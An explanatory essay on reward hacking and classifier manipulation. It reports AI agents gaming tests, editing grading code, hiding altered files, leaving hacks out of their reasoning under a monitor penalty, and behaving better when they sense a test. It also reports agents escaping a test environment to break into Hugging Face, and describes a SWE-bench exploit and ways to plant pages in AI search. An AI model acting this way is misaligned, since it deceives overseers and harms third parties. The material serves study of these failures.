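The chatbot then answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle, called reinforcement learning, repeats many thousands of times.

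The reward model only approximates what people want. Raters may have preferred longer answers because those happened to contain more information, and the reward model may have learned to give some credit for length alone. The chatbot's answers vary at random, and those with more padding score slightly higher. Training then makes padding more common, and the next round starts with a chatbot that already pads more. This can happen even if nobody has noticed the error and the chatbot has no information about the reward model.

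At first, most of this pressure improves the answers. An untrained chatbot's answers have many flaws that the reward model penalises, so the easiest way to raise the score is usually to give a better answer. Those improvements gradually run out, but the reward model's errors remain. It also has to score answers that are less and less like the ones raters judged. Beyond some point, most further increases in the score come from errors, and the answers get worse.

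### Measuring the turning point

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against these, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

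The small models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then typically fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against a distance, d, which measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from what the language model would originally have written. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

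The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, they found that the gold score improved by roughly

d(α − βd),

where α reflects how much good the first bit of optimisation does and β how quickly the errors catch up. For reinforcement learning, the curve had a similar shape but a slightly different formula. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives these results.

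| Answers to choose from | d | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, the top-scoring answer out of 22,000 is no better than the top-scoring answer out of six, and the top-scoring answer out of 24 million is no better than the first one generated. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, gave better results.

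The experiment included a gold score, which real developers don't have. A company that tracks only its reward model's score sees it keep rising and can't tell when it should have stopped optimizing. But the experiment's gold score came from a model rather than a person, and the language models were small by current standards.

Since then, developers have begun to do much of their training on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. These graders make different mistakes from a reward model. Some models can now also run programs, so they may be able to read or alter the tests, whereas a chatbot can only write an answer to be scored.

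### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

An AI agent is a model that can act by itself, for example by editing files and running commands. The tests for a coding agent typically run its program on a few inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. If the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and the tests use three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists and returns them will pass without sorting anything. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking.

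*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects several real cases. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported that the model scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test that asks agents to fix real software bugs. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's history. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in more than 30% of runs in some of its tests.

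Anthropic measures this tendency by giving its models coding problems that can't be solved honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hacking rate as 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to hack. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was 45.0% without the instruction and 37.5% with it. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with such an instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). Telling a model not to cheat therefore helps in some cases but is unreliable.

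In ordinary work, outright cheating seems less common than poor results on anything the visible tests leave out. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. Each model tried each task eight times. The models could test their work on some cases, and the researchers then scored it on those cases and on hidden ones.

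On a scale of 0 to 100, the agents' work scored an average of 18 points higher on the cases they could see than on the hidden ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, 35 points. One task was to write a program that rebuilds machine parts from drawings. Argon's best attempt reproduced both example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two similar hidden parts. One in seven software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones.

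Most of this gap probably isn't cheating. An honest engineer with only a few test cases would also do worse on new ones, and some tasks deliberately used hidden cases of a different kind. The gap was 10.6 points where the hidden and visible cases were alike and 23.8 where they differed. Reviewers checked all 2,912 runs and found attempts to raise the score without doing the work in only 38 (1.3%). Argon again had the highest rate, 5.3%. It wrote special shortcuts for the functions in the visible tests, and those shortcuts failed the hidden checks. Cole and colleagues suggest that training which rewards passing visible tests could explain why some models fit those tests so closely, but they haven't tested this.

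Their results also fit the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. Choosing the attempt with the highest visible score out of a model's eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points, about half the gain from a perfect choice. An imperfect grader is still useful for choosing among so few attempts. But this helped least on tasks where visible scores were most inflated. On the three tasks that involved rebuilding parts, Argon's top attempt by visible score did no better than a random one.

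Models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December test in which the safety company Gray Swan gave models 25 scenarios that offered a way to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A Ukrainian report on the same test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

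A low score on a cheating test could be misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a scenario designed to tempt it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured how agents behave. With the same line, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings very tentative, and they cover one scenario. They are a reason to check whether the models behind Gray Swan's figures could tell that they were being tested, but they don't show that those figures are too low.

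### A penalty on written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it for signs of cheating. A model about to return three stored answers may well write that the tests only cover three lists. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of why Google avoids penalising such passages in training. In one training run, a penalty intended for shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning.

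The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that cheating increased during the run, although anyone reading only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks, which a reader of the reasoning would miss, rose from 11 to 46.

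This is Goodhart's law applied to a detector. The words were a good sign of hacking until training penalised them, just as years at an address were a good sign of repayment until the bank gave points for them. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, but it would lose whatever reward they earned. If it only stopped mentioning them, it would keep that reward. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, so it favoured leaving the shortcuts unmentioned, and would have done so even without any intent to conceal them.

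The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released. But in a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a much more likely cause than training in general. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a model for planning hacks in its reasoning, it learned to leave out the plans and kept hacking.

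The reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end, so it still had some use as a detector. However, Google could calculate that figure only because it could also spot hacks by looking at the solutions.

### Developers who choose their best score

If a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score on a public leaderboard, it is doing what Gao and colleagues did when they generated n answers and kept the best.

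Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a popular site, ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the same kind of formula that reward models use. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had privately tested many versions of their models there, and that the site published a rating only for the version they released. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

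The highest of many ratings tends to be too high even if the versions rated are equally good, because each rating includes some luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

We can estimate the size of the effect from the site's margins of error. The first copy's rating had a margin of about 21 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 11. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average two standard deviations above the mean, so a developer that tested 27 identical models could expect the best one to appear about 22 points better than it was.

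The company that runs the site, now called Arena, replied that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the advantage soon fades. This is true of the part of the advantage that comes from luck. If a model's lucky rating comes from 1,000 votes and the public then adds 3,000 more, only a quarter of the 22 points remains. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more votes come in. It also objected to a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of ratings. This objection is also fair. Elsewhere, the paper gives a gain of only about 50 points from 20 versions.

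Arena's reply to the experiment with identical copies is weaker. It argued that the two ratings were within each other's margin of error, so they gave no evidence of a real difference. But nobody had claimed a real difference. The problem is that a developer who can pick the higher rating benefits from luck.

Arena had earlier responded that developers couldn't just report their highest score, since it published only the score of the model they released. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by this answer, because a company can look at all its private scores before it decides which model to release. Arena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes come in. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a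 time.

If a model is better at pleasing Chatbot Arena's visitors but no better at anything else, more votes won't correct its rating. Arena considers it good if its ratings help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies are fitting their models to the site. They showed that a model trained partly on Chatbot Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, up from 23.5% without such data, but improved little on other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model as its judge, so the result isn't direct evidence about human voters. There is therefore better evidence that companies can fit their models to this style of test than of how far they have done so on the site itself.

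Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and Arena was defending its own leaderboard. Neither side accuses Meta of breaking a rule. Choosing the best of several models is normal in AI development, and a company could inflate its rating this way without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Benchmarks that an agent can pass without trying

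Many other rankings rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI tool that looks for ways to cheat on benchmarks, and tried it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It produced a working cheat for all ten, and on nine of them the cheat got a nearly perfect score without solving a single task.

The SWE-bench benchmark is a simple example. It runs its tests in the same software environment that the agent has just edited. It first restores the official test files but leaves any new files in place. The program that runs the tests automatically loads any file with a particular name, so an agent can add a nine-line file with that name that changes every result to a pass.

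BenchJack found 219 flaws, though many affect only one task. Wang and colleagues told the tool to look for cheats, so the ones it found show what agents could do, not what they have done. Still, any developer who trains a model on tasks with similar flaws rewards the model for finding them.

The researchers then had another AI agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original cheats stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones. Only four benchmarks became much harder to cheat on. After three rounds of repairs, those four had fewer than 10% of their tasks still open to cheating, and on two of them BenchJack found no way to cheat. Most of the rest had a more basic problem that small repairs couldn't solve, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place.

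OWE-Bench avoids that problem by grading on a separate system with its own clean copy of the checking code. Some agents tried to tamper with the grading, but no attempt raised a score. One edited the program that collected its changes, to hide that it had altered files it wasn't supposed to touch.

### Is an optimiser an adversary?

Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure adversarial only if someone with different goals causes it. A training program has no goals of its own; it adjusts numbers to raise a score. John_Maxwell had this sort of case in mind when arguing that Goodhart's law and adversarial examples have little in common.

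*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that designers should assume the grader will be exploited. FAR.AI notes that most plans for making advanced AI safe use a "helper" model to train or check a main one. It thinks any such helper is exploitable by default because, to its knowledge, no machine-learning system with a non-trivial job has ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

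KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but researchers at FAR.AI trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They had chosen Go because they expected programs as strong as KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit. So making a grader more capable may not stop AI systems from exploiting it.

How much a weakness matters depends on whether the main system can exploit it and whether anything rewards the system for doing so. FAR.AI rated five uses of a helper on both counts, and describes the ratings as subjective.

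| How the helper is used | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model scores the main system in training | Medium | High | High |
| AI helps people to judge the main system's work | Medium | High | High |
| The main system learns to copy examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| The main system imitates several copies of a trusted model working together | High | Low | Medium |
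| A tool tests or inspects the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high in the first two rows because training directly raises the helper's score. In the third row, the main system only has to match its examples, so it gains nothing by fooling the helper. A tool used only for inspection also gives no reward for fooling it, but some pressure to do so remains if developers discard failing versions and keep adjusting until one passes.

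Exploitable helpers may not always be exploited badly. The opponent that beat KataGo came from people who set out to beat it, whereas FAR.AI concedes that the "adversary" in training may be a "relatively stupid optimization process". In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores rose before they fell, so training against a flawed reward model can help a lot if it stops in time. Unlike an email provider facing a spammer, the developer also controls the search, and can end it or collect new human judgements when the answers start to go wrong. FAR.AI replies that the main system may find new errors faster than people can correct them.

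FAR.AI's argument is about learned models, but some graders are ordinary programs. The separate grader in OWE-Bench withstood every attempt to tamper with it, but agents still fitted their work to the visible cases.

The word "adversary" suits some agents better than it suits the training program. In OWE-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol tried to recover the hidden cases by guessing the secret numbers used to generate them. Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt mentioned a test of its behaviour. Whatever is going on inside it, an agent that looks for the answers, or acts differently when it may be under observation, poses much the same problem for its developer as a person who does so. FAR.AI thought in 2023 that a system would have a reason to fool even a one-off final check if it understood its situation and had long-term aims. The Fable 5.2 result is tentative evidence for the first condition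 but is not evidence for or against the second.

Such behaviour can also arise without any intention. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. On that approach, answers that don't mention shortcuts can become more common because they scored better, as seems to have happened in Google's run. A developer who wants to prevent this would then do better to look for what the grader rewarded than for a motive in the model.

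FAR.AI's presumption is therefore strongest where a learned grader scores attempts throughout a long training run. Training makes many attempts, gets a score for each, and will exploit any grader error that raises the score, even if nobody is trying to fool the grader. The presumption is weaker for a tool that inspects a finished model once, and for choosing among eight attempts, where even an imperfect score usually helped.

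## The argument that any valuable classifier will be attacked

FAR.AI's presumption covers models that help train or check other models. Some people extend it to all classifiers and expect manipulation wherever a decision is worth something. Their argument has five premises.

1. The classifier's decisions are worth something to people whose interests differ from its owner's.
2. Those people can change what the classifier sees.
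3. They can learn which changes alter the decision.
4. Making those changes costs them less than they gain, and less than any other way of getting the same result.
5. Designers can't reliably tell in advance which classifiers meet these conditions.

Designers should therefore assume that somebody will try to subvert any valuable classifier they build.

The first four premises explain why spammers attack filters and why somebody changed three million Colombians' poverty scores, but alone they show only that some classifiers attract manipulation. The argument also needs the claim about designers' ignorance to cover the other classifiers.

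### Metadata and web links

Cory Doctorow's *Metacrap* (2001) made an early version of the argument about web search. Many people at the time hoped that website owners would label their pages with accurate metadata, such as keywords, titles and prices, so that search programs could find exactly what a user wanted. Doctorow called this a pipe dream and gave seven reasons, the first of which was that people lie. He wrote that metadata "exists in a competitive world". Sellers compete for customers, so if false labels bring in visitors, sellers will use them and the labels will soon be worthless.

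Most of the other reasons don't involve lying. Doctorow joked that half the pages on the free hosting site Geocities were called "Please title this page". Sellers on eBay listed Palm Pilots, a popular pocket computer, as "Plam Pilots", and buyers who searched for the correct name wouldn't find them. People with a clear reason to influence a search result may therefore do it badly or not at all.

Doctorow did trust the links between pages. Google ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, and he thought this "far more reliable" than labels that people write in order to be found. That was reasonable in 2001, when most authors linked to a page because they liked it. But the effect of links on rank gave people a reason to fake them. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "link spam alliances" from as early as 2005, and later studies of hijacked websites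 and networks of blogs that existed to sell links.

### Planting pages for AI search

AI assistants now search the web for their users, pass the pages they find to a language model and give a single answer with a list of sources. The assistant has to classify pages as worth using or not, and a company gains if its own pages are used. Some businesses now sell this kind of influence under the name generative engine optimisation (GEO).

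An attack can be very easy. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had heard publishing an article on your own website could be enough to change a chatbot's answers. He put up a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were soon describing him as a talented hot dog eater. This took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, which adds that almost nobody searches for this topic, so his page had little competition.

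Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They identified the websites that ten AI assistants cited most, and found that 15 of the 22 publishing platforms they tried had few barriers to a new account. They then invented a concept and published articles about it on platforms the assistants often cited. Within seven days, eight of the ten assistants had cited the articles. In a comparison on other topics, the choice of platform mattered much more than the number of posts, and 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site received no citations in a week.

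Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and one assistant cited a post within an hour. This was a single purchase, and they don't claim that anyone can reliably control what an assistant says. An invented topic is also the easiest to plant, since no other page mentions it. When the researchers tried other topics, they mostly failed to get cited, according to *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026).

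Tang and colleagues studied a vendor's real customers. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts promoting the same clients. They found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. They examined 1,985 of these closely and identified 466,357 articles as probable paid promotion, mostly for ordinary products such as skincare and liver tablets. On Bilibili, the platform they studied most, the typical account had nine followers, so it can't have relied on followers for readers.

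The researchers then asked nine Chinese and American assistants the kinds of questions that the articles were written to answer. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting apparent copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and counting every page that named the client raises it to 20%, though some of those pages were genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in the category in 68%.

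These figures don't show that the articles caused the recommendations. Clients that published more weren't named more often, and some were well known anyway. The researchers also chose questions that the network was targeting, so the percentages don't apply to AI answers in general.

AI assistants responded differently to one bicycle maker's promotional campaign. The campaign used 1,185 articles from 188 accounts, which often described a traditional ranking of brands with "one king and four queens" and named the bicycle maker as king. When asked to rank road bikes, Baidu's assistant repeated this in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the bicycle maker's title to commercial promotion.

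### Who gains from a wrong decision?

A decision can matter a lot without anyone wanting it to be wrong. If a hospital uses software to check a photograph of a mole for cancer, the patient and the doctor both want the right answer. Samuel Finlayson, who led a 2019 paper warning about attacks on medical AI, accepts this in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019). Designers should ask whether the people who send in data want something different from the system's owner, and Finlayson thinks that in many settings the answer "may simply be 'no'". He adds that people have known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade, yet few seem motivated to do it.

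However, an owner can put an old classifier to a new use. Doctorow's 2019 Boing Boing post, *Towards a general theory of "adversarial examples"*, gives the example of software that diagnoses skin cancer, which seems an unlikely target. A dishonest doctor might want it to find more cancer so they can bill for more treatment, and an insurer might want it to find less. If insurers began to require a "malignant" result before paying to remove a mole, some users would have a reason to deceive the software.

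The first premise is therefore true of some uses of a classifier and false of others. It also requires "valuable" to mean that somebody would benefit from a wrong decision, since a correct diagnosis is valuable to everyone.

### Reaching the input and learning what works

Many attackers can't directly edit a classifier's input. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on a team's experience of testing AI systems used by millions of people. In many of these systems, an attacker couldn't alter the image and would have had to put a specially made object in front of the camera, which takes much more skill and money.

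But people often don't need to tamper with anything. A dermatologist can hold the camera at a slightly different angle, or take six photographs and send the most alarming one. Finlayson and his co-authors suggested that hospitals could store a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera takes it, so that an insurer could detect later changes. All six photographs would pass that check because none of them was changed after it was taken.

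Attackers also have to find out which changes work. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites a study in which attacks always succeeded when the attacker knew everything about the model, but at most 33% of the time when the attacker's knowledge was incomplete. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every part of the system.

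This protects an owner who allows only a few attempts, unlike the Australian platforms that let users repeat a face check ten times or more.

AI search makes manipulation easier to learn, because assistants list their sources and a company can read the list to see where it should publish. The company can also pay a vendor for advice, though the advice may not be very good. Tang and colleagues found no link between how much a vendor's client published and how often assistants named it, yet clients kept paying. People will attempt manipulation if they merely believe they know what works, so a classifier's owner may have to deal with many attempts, most of which fail.

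### Is it the cheapest route?

The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy, because attackers often have an easier option than deceiving a model. Raff and colleagues pointed out that malware authors can buy tools that disguise a program, so they don't need machine learning to design one that a detector will miss. Evtimov and colleagues also thought simple attacks were more likely than sophisticated ones, but added that the simple ones were "just as hard to defend against".

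This counts against the argument only if the easier option doesn't involve fooling the classifier. A criminal who disguises malware with a bought tool still gets it past the detector, so the detector's owner has the same problem. But a thief who can log in remotely with an employee's stolen password doesn't need to fool the face recognition at the building's door, so nobody attacks the classifier, although its owner is still harmed.

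Costs also include the risk of punishment, so the technically easiest method may be a bad bargain. Suppose an insurer pays $500 for removing a mole if its software considers the mole malignant (all the numbers here are invented). A dishonest clinic could send a photograph of another patient's cancer, which works 90% of the time but carries a 2% risk of a $50,000 penalty. On average, each attempt brings in

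0.9 × $500 − 0.02 × $50,000 = −$550.

Sending the worst-looking of several genuine photographs might work only 30% of the time, but if nobody would punish it, it gains $150 on average. Finlayson expects real doctors to reason roughly this way. They would hesitate to send a fake image, for moral and legal reasons, but many would be comfortable choosing the photograph most likely to work.

These costs can fall after a classifier is in use. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that generative AI has made it easier to run websites full of junk articles that exist to earn advertising money. Requests for adverts on such pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. These figures measure how much advertising the pages carry rather than how often they mislead an assistant, but they suggest that filling the web with text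 has become very cheap.

### Can designers tell in advance?

Designers can often see a conflict of interest if they look for one. It was easy to predict that 15-year-olds would try to get past an age check, and the Australian regulator warned platforms about it. In 2019, Finlayson and his colleagues found that senior people at hospitals and insurers who were investing heavily in machine learning generally hadn't heard of adversarial examples. This shows that they hadn't asked whether anyone would manipulate their systems, but they might have worked out the answer if they had.

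Predicting how people will attack a classifier is harder than predicting that they will. The safeguards on Colombia's poverty score, for example, didn't stop people from changing the answers. Doctorow is an even better example. He expected people to lie whenever it benefited them, and was writing about that problem, but he still recommended links as the reliable alternative.

New uses are also hard to foresee, because the designer of a diagnostic tool doesn't decide what insurers will do with it. The fifth premise is therefore largely right about future methods and uses. It is wrong about most present motives, because a designer can find out whether anyone now gains from a wrong decision and doesn't need to assume it.

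### The dispute over medical AI

Medicine is a difficult test for the argument because enormous sums are at stake, yet the predicted attack has been slow to appear. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues warned of this attack in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in Science in March 2019. They used a photograph of a harmless mole that a classifier had called benign with over 99% confidence, and showed that adding a pattern too faint to see could make the classifier call it malignant with 100% confidence.

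They expected billing to provide the motive. American insurers use fraud-detection software to help decide which claims to pay, and hospitals want the largest payment they can get. Many already practised upcoding, billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. Others stayed within the rules but chose accurate codes that insurers were more likely to accept. For example, the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors not to enter the code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It told them to enter the specific conditions that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure.

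Finlayson and colleagues therefore predicted that fraud would escalate. If insurers required a photograph of each mole, fraudsters would first send pictures of other patients' moles. If insurers then checked whose mole it was, fraudsters would alter the pictures in ways people couldn't see. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care.

Raff, Lantzy and Maier replied the same year. As Raff and colleagues summarise it, secretly altering a scan to change a diagnosis takes considerably more effort than altering the patient's medical record, which achieves the same thing. This is a strong objection to the threat of an intruder who wants to change somebody's diagnosis. But Finlayson had already told Axios, in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), that such an intruder wasn't the worry, since there are "way more effective ways to kill a person". He had in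 mind doctors and hospitals who submit the data as part of their job.

The objection is even stronger against the idea that a hospital would make invisible alterations, because a hospital writes the record and doesn't have to break into anything. However, a hospital that exaggerates a record to get a claim approved is still manipulating the insurer's classifier. The two sides therefore disagree much more about the method than about whether manipulation will happen.

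### Billing codes since hospitals adopted AI

Many American hospitals now use AI to listen to appointments, write the notes and suggest billing codes. Insurers say that bills have risen as a result. Blue Cross Blue Shield, a large group of health insurers, analysed the use of a code for anaemia caused by heavy bleeding (Fortune, 2026). At some hospitals, the share of maternity admissions with this code rose from 4% in 2022 to 12.3% in 2025, while the number of blood transfusions, a common treatment for the condition, hardly changed. An audit of the hospital system with the steepest rise found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria.

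The insurers put the extra maternity spending at $22 million over three years. They estimated that AI-assisted coding had added $2.3 billion in spending across all kinds of care, according to *Payer study* (2026), an article from HFMA, an association of health-care finance managers.

Hospitals dispute this. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims "unsubstantiated" and says they don't account for the ageing of the population or hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. An expert quoted by HFMA argued that the records had simply become more accurate. Ageing is a poor explanation for a threefold rise among new mothers in three years. Better records are a more plausible explanation, because software that detects every mild case of anaemia would add codes without adding transfusions. But if better records explained the rise, most of the cases should have met the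 clinical criteria, and at the one system with a reported audit, most didn't.

That system was the most extreme, so its result may not apply to others. The link with AI is also indirect. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* looked at hospitals that had publicly said they used AI, or whose suppliers had said so. Those hospitals may differ from others in many ways, including how keen they are to increase their income.

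Evidence from outside the insurance industry also supports this view, but no more conclusively. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* describes an analysis by the data firm Trilliant Health, which found a shift towards better-paid appointment codes between 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that had adopted AI note-taking. Trilliant also reported that the tools record appointments more thoroughly. Axios reported in April 2026 that insurers and hospitals in one working group agreed that coding had become more intensive, especially in 2025, although good data for that year didn't exist yet.

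If the increase is partly manipulation, the evidence supports Finlayson and colleagues about where it would appear, and Raff, Lantzy and Maier about how people would do it. Insurers complain that hospitals are putting more diagnoses in the record. None of the reports describes anyone disguising an image or searching for inputs that fool an insurer's model. Finlayson said in 2019 that attacks on images weren't yet realistic because he couldn't find an insurer that used image classifiers to approve claims, so that part of the prediction hadn't been properly tested.

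Gaming may not even require intent. A hospital that tried several coding tools and kept the one that brought in the most money could end up with one that exaggerates, much as training favours whatever a grader rewards. Insurers have a similar incentive, and Gale (2026) notes that they now use AI to audit and refuse claims.

### When everything counts as an attack

The argument can become impossible to refute if its supporters don't define "valuable" independently of whether a classifier is attacked. Suppose a classifier runs for ten years and nobody manipulates it. A supporter could answer that the classifier can't have been very valuable. The claim would then be true by definition, and a designer couldn't use it to predict whether the next classifier will be attacked.

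The word "attack" can be defined too broadly in the same way. In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, a reply to Finlayson and colleagues, Slee (2019) objects that some researchers count any attempt to influence a model's output as an attack, which "makes an attacker of anyone who has put effort into writing an appealing resume". Slee contrasts attacks with workarounds, where somebody changes an input to correct the system's mistake. In Ontario, for example, welfare caseworkers who had to enter their clients' details into a scoring system learned to phrase them so that the decision matched their own reading of the client's needs and the law.

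Researchers in a laboratory know the right answer, so they can tell an attack from a workaround, but in practice people may disagree about whether a mole is cancerous or a family is in need. Slee therefore thinks that treating doctors as the likely attackers means taking the insurer's side, and that fingerprinting images would stop honest workarounds along with fraud.

Slee's point doesn't defeat the argument, but its supporters have to define "valuable" and "attack" in advance. They could call a classifier valuable if a wrong decision is worth at least, say, $100 to somebody who can influence the input. They could call a change to the input an attack only if the classifier's owner would reject it knowing all the facts. Under that definition, a doctor who chooses an accurate code to get a patient necessary treatment might or might not be attacking the classifier, depending on what the insurer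 had agreed to cover, but adding a diagnosis that the patient doesn't have would clearly be an attack. A valuable classifier that was never attacked, by these definitions, would be a counterexample to the argument.

### The cases people hear about

Most of the evidence for the argument comes from classifiers that somebody manipulated. Journalists rarely report on classifiers that work for years without trouble, such as a filter that sorts invoices. Tang and colleagues began with a vendor that sells manipulation, so they were bound to find some. Such cases show that attacks happen but can't show how common they are among valuable classifiers.

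Raff and colleagues looked for cases in which someone had maliciously attacked a real organisation. They took examples from a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, kept by the research organisation MITRE, and added some well-known papers that described their attacks as practical. Most of the eight examples did not meet this standard. In several, academics had carried out the attack, or security researchers had found a weakness and reported it to the company.

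But they had excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone. That was sensible for a study of machine-learning attacks, though it leaves out most of the manipulation of the poverty score and the age checks, where people typed in false information. Every list also leaves out manipulation that nobody has detected.

These biases work in opposite directions, and the available evidence doesn't show which is larger. A better test would be to list a few hundred classifiers at launch, record who could gain from a wrong decision, and check all of them equally carefully for attacks a few years later.

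### An unsolved problem and a real threat

Researchers have found ways to fool essentially every type of machine-learning model they have tried. These results support the argument less than they seem to, because they show only that attackers could fool a classifier, not that anybody wants to or would find it worthwhile.

Olsson (2019) drew this distinction in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, a few days after the article in Science appeared. An unsolved research problem is something nobody yet knows how to do, such as building an image classifier that never makes absurd mistakes. A real-world threat requires a particular person with a reason to cause a particular mistake and a practical way to do it. Olsson thought specialists usually understood the difference but journalists and policymakers often missed it.

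A problem can be worth solving even if it threatens nobody. In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labeled it guacamole. "This is not a real threat," the security researcher Nicholas Carlini says of it in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, but he thinks it reveals something fundamental about how these models work. Finlayson similarly says such examples are worth studying because they show how badly a model can do on unfamiliar data, whether or not an attacker supplies it.

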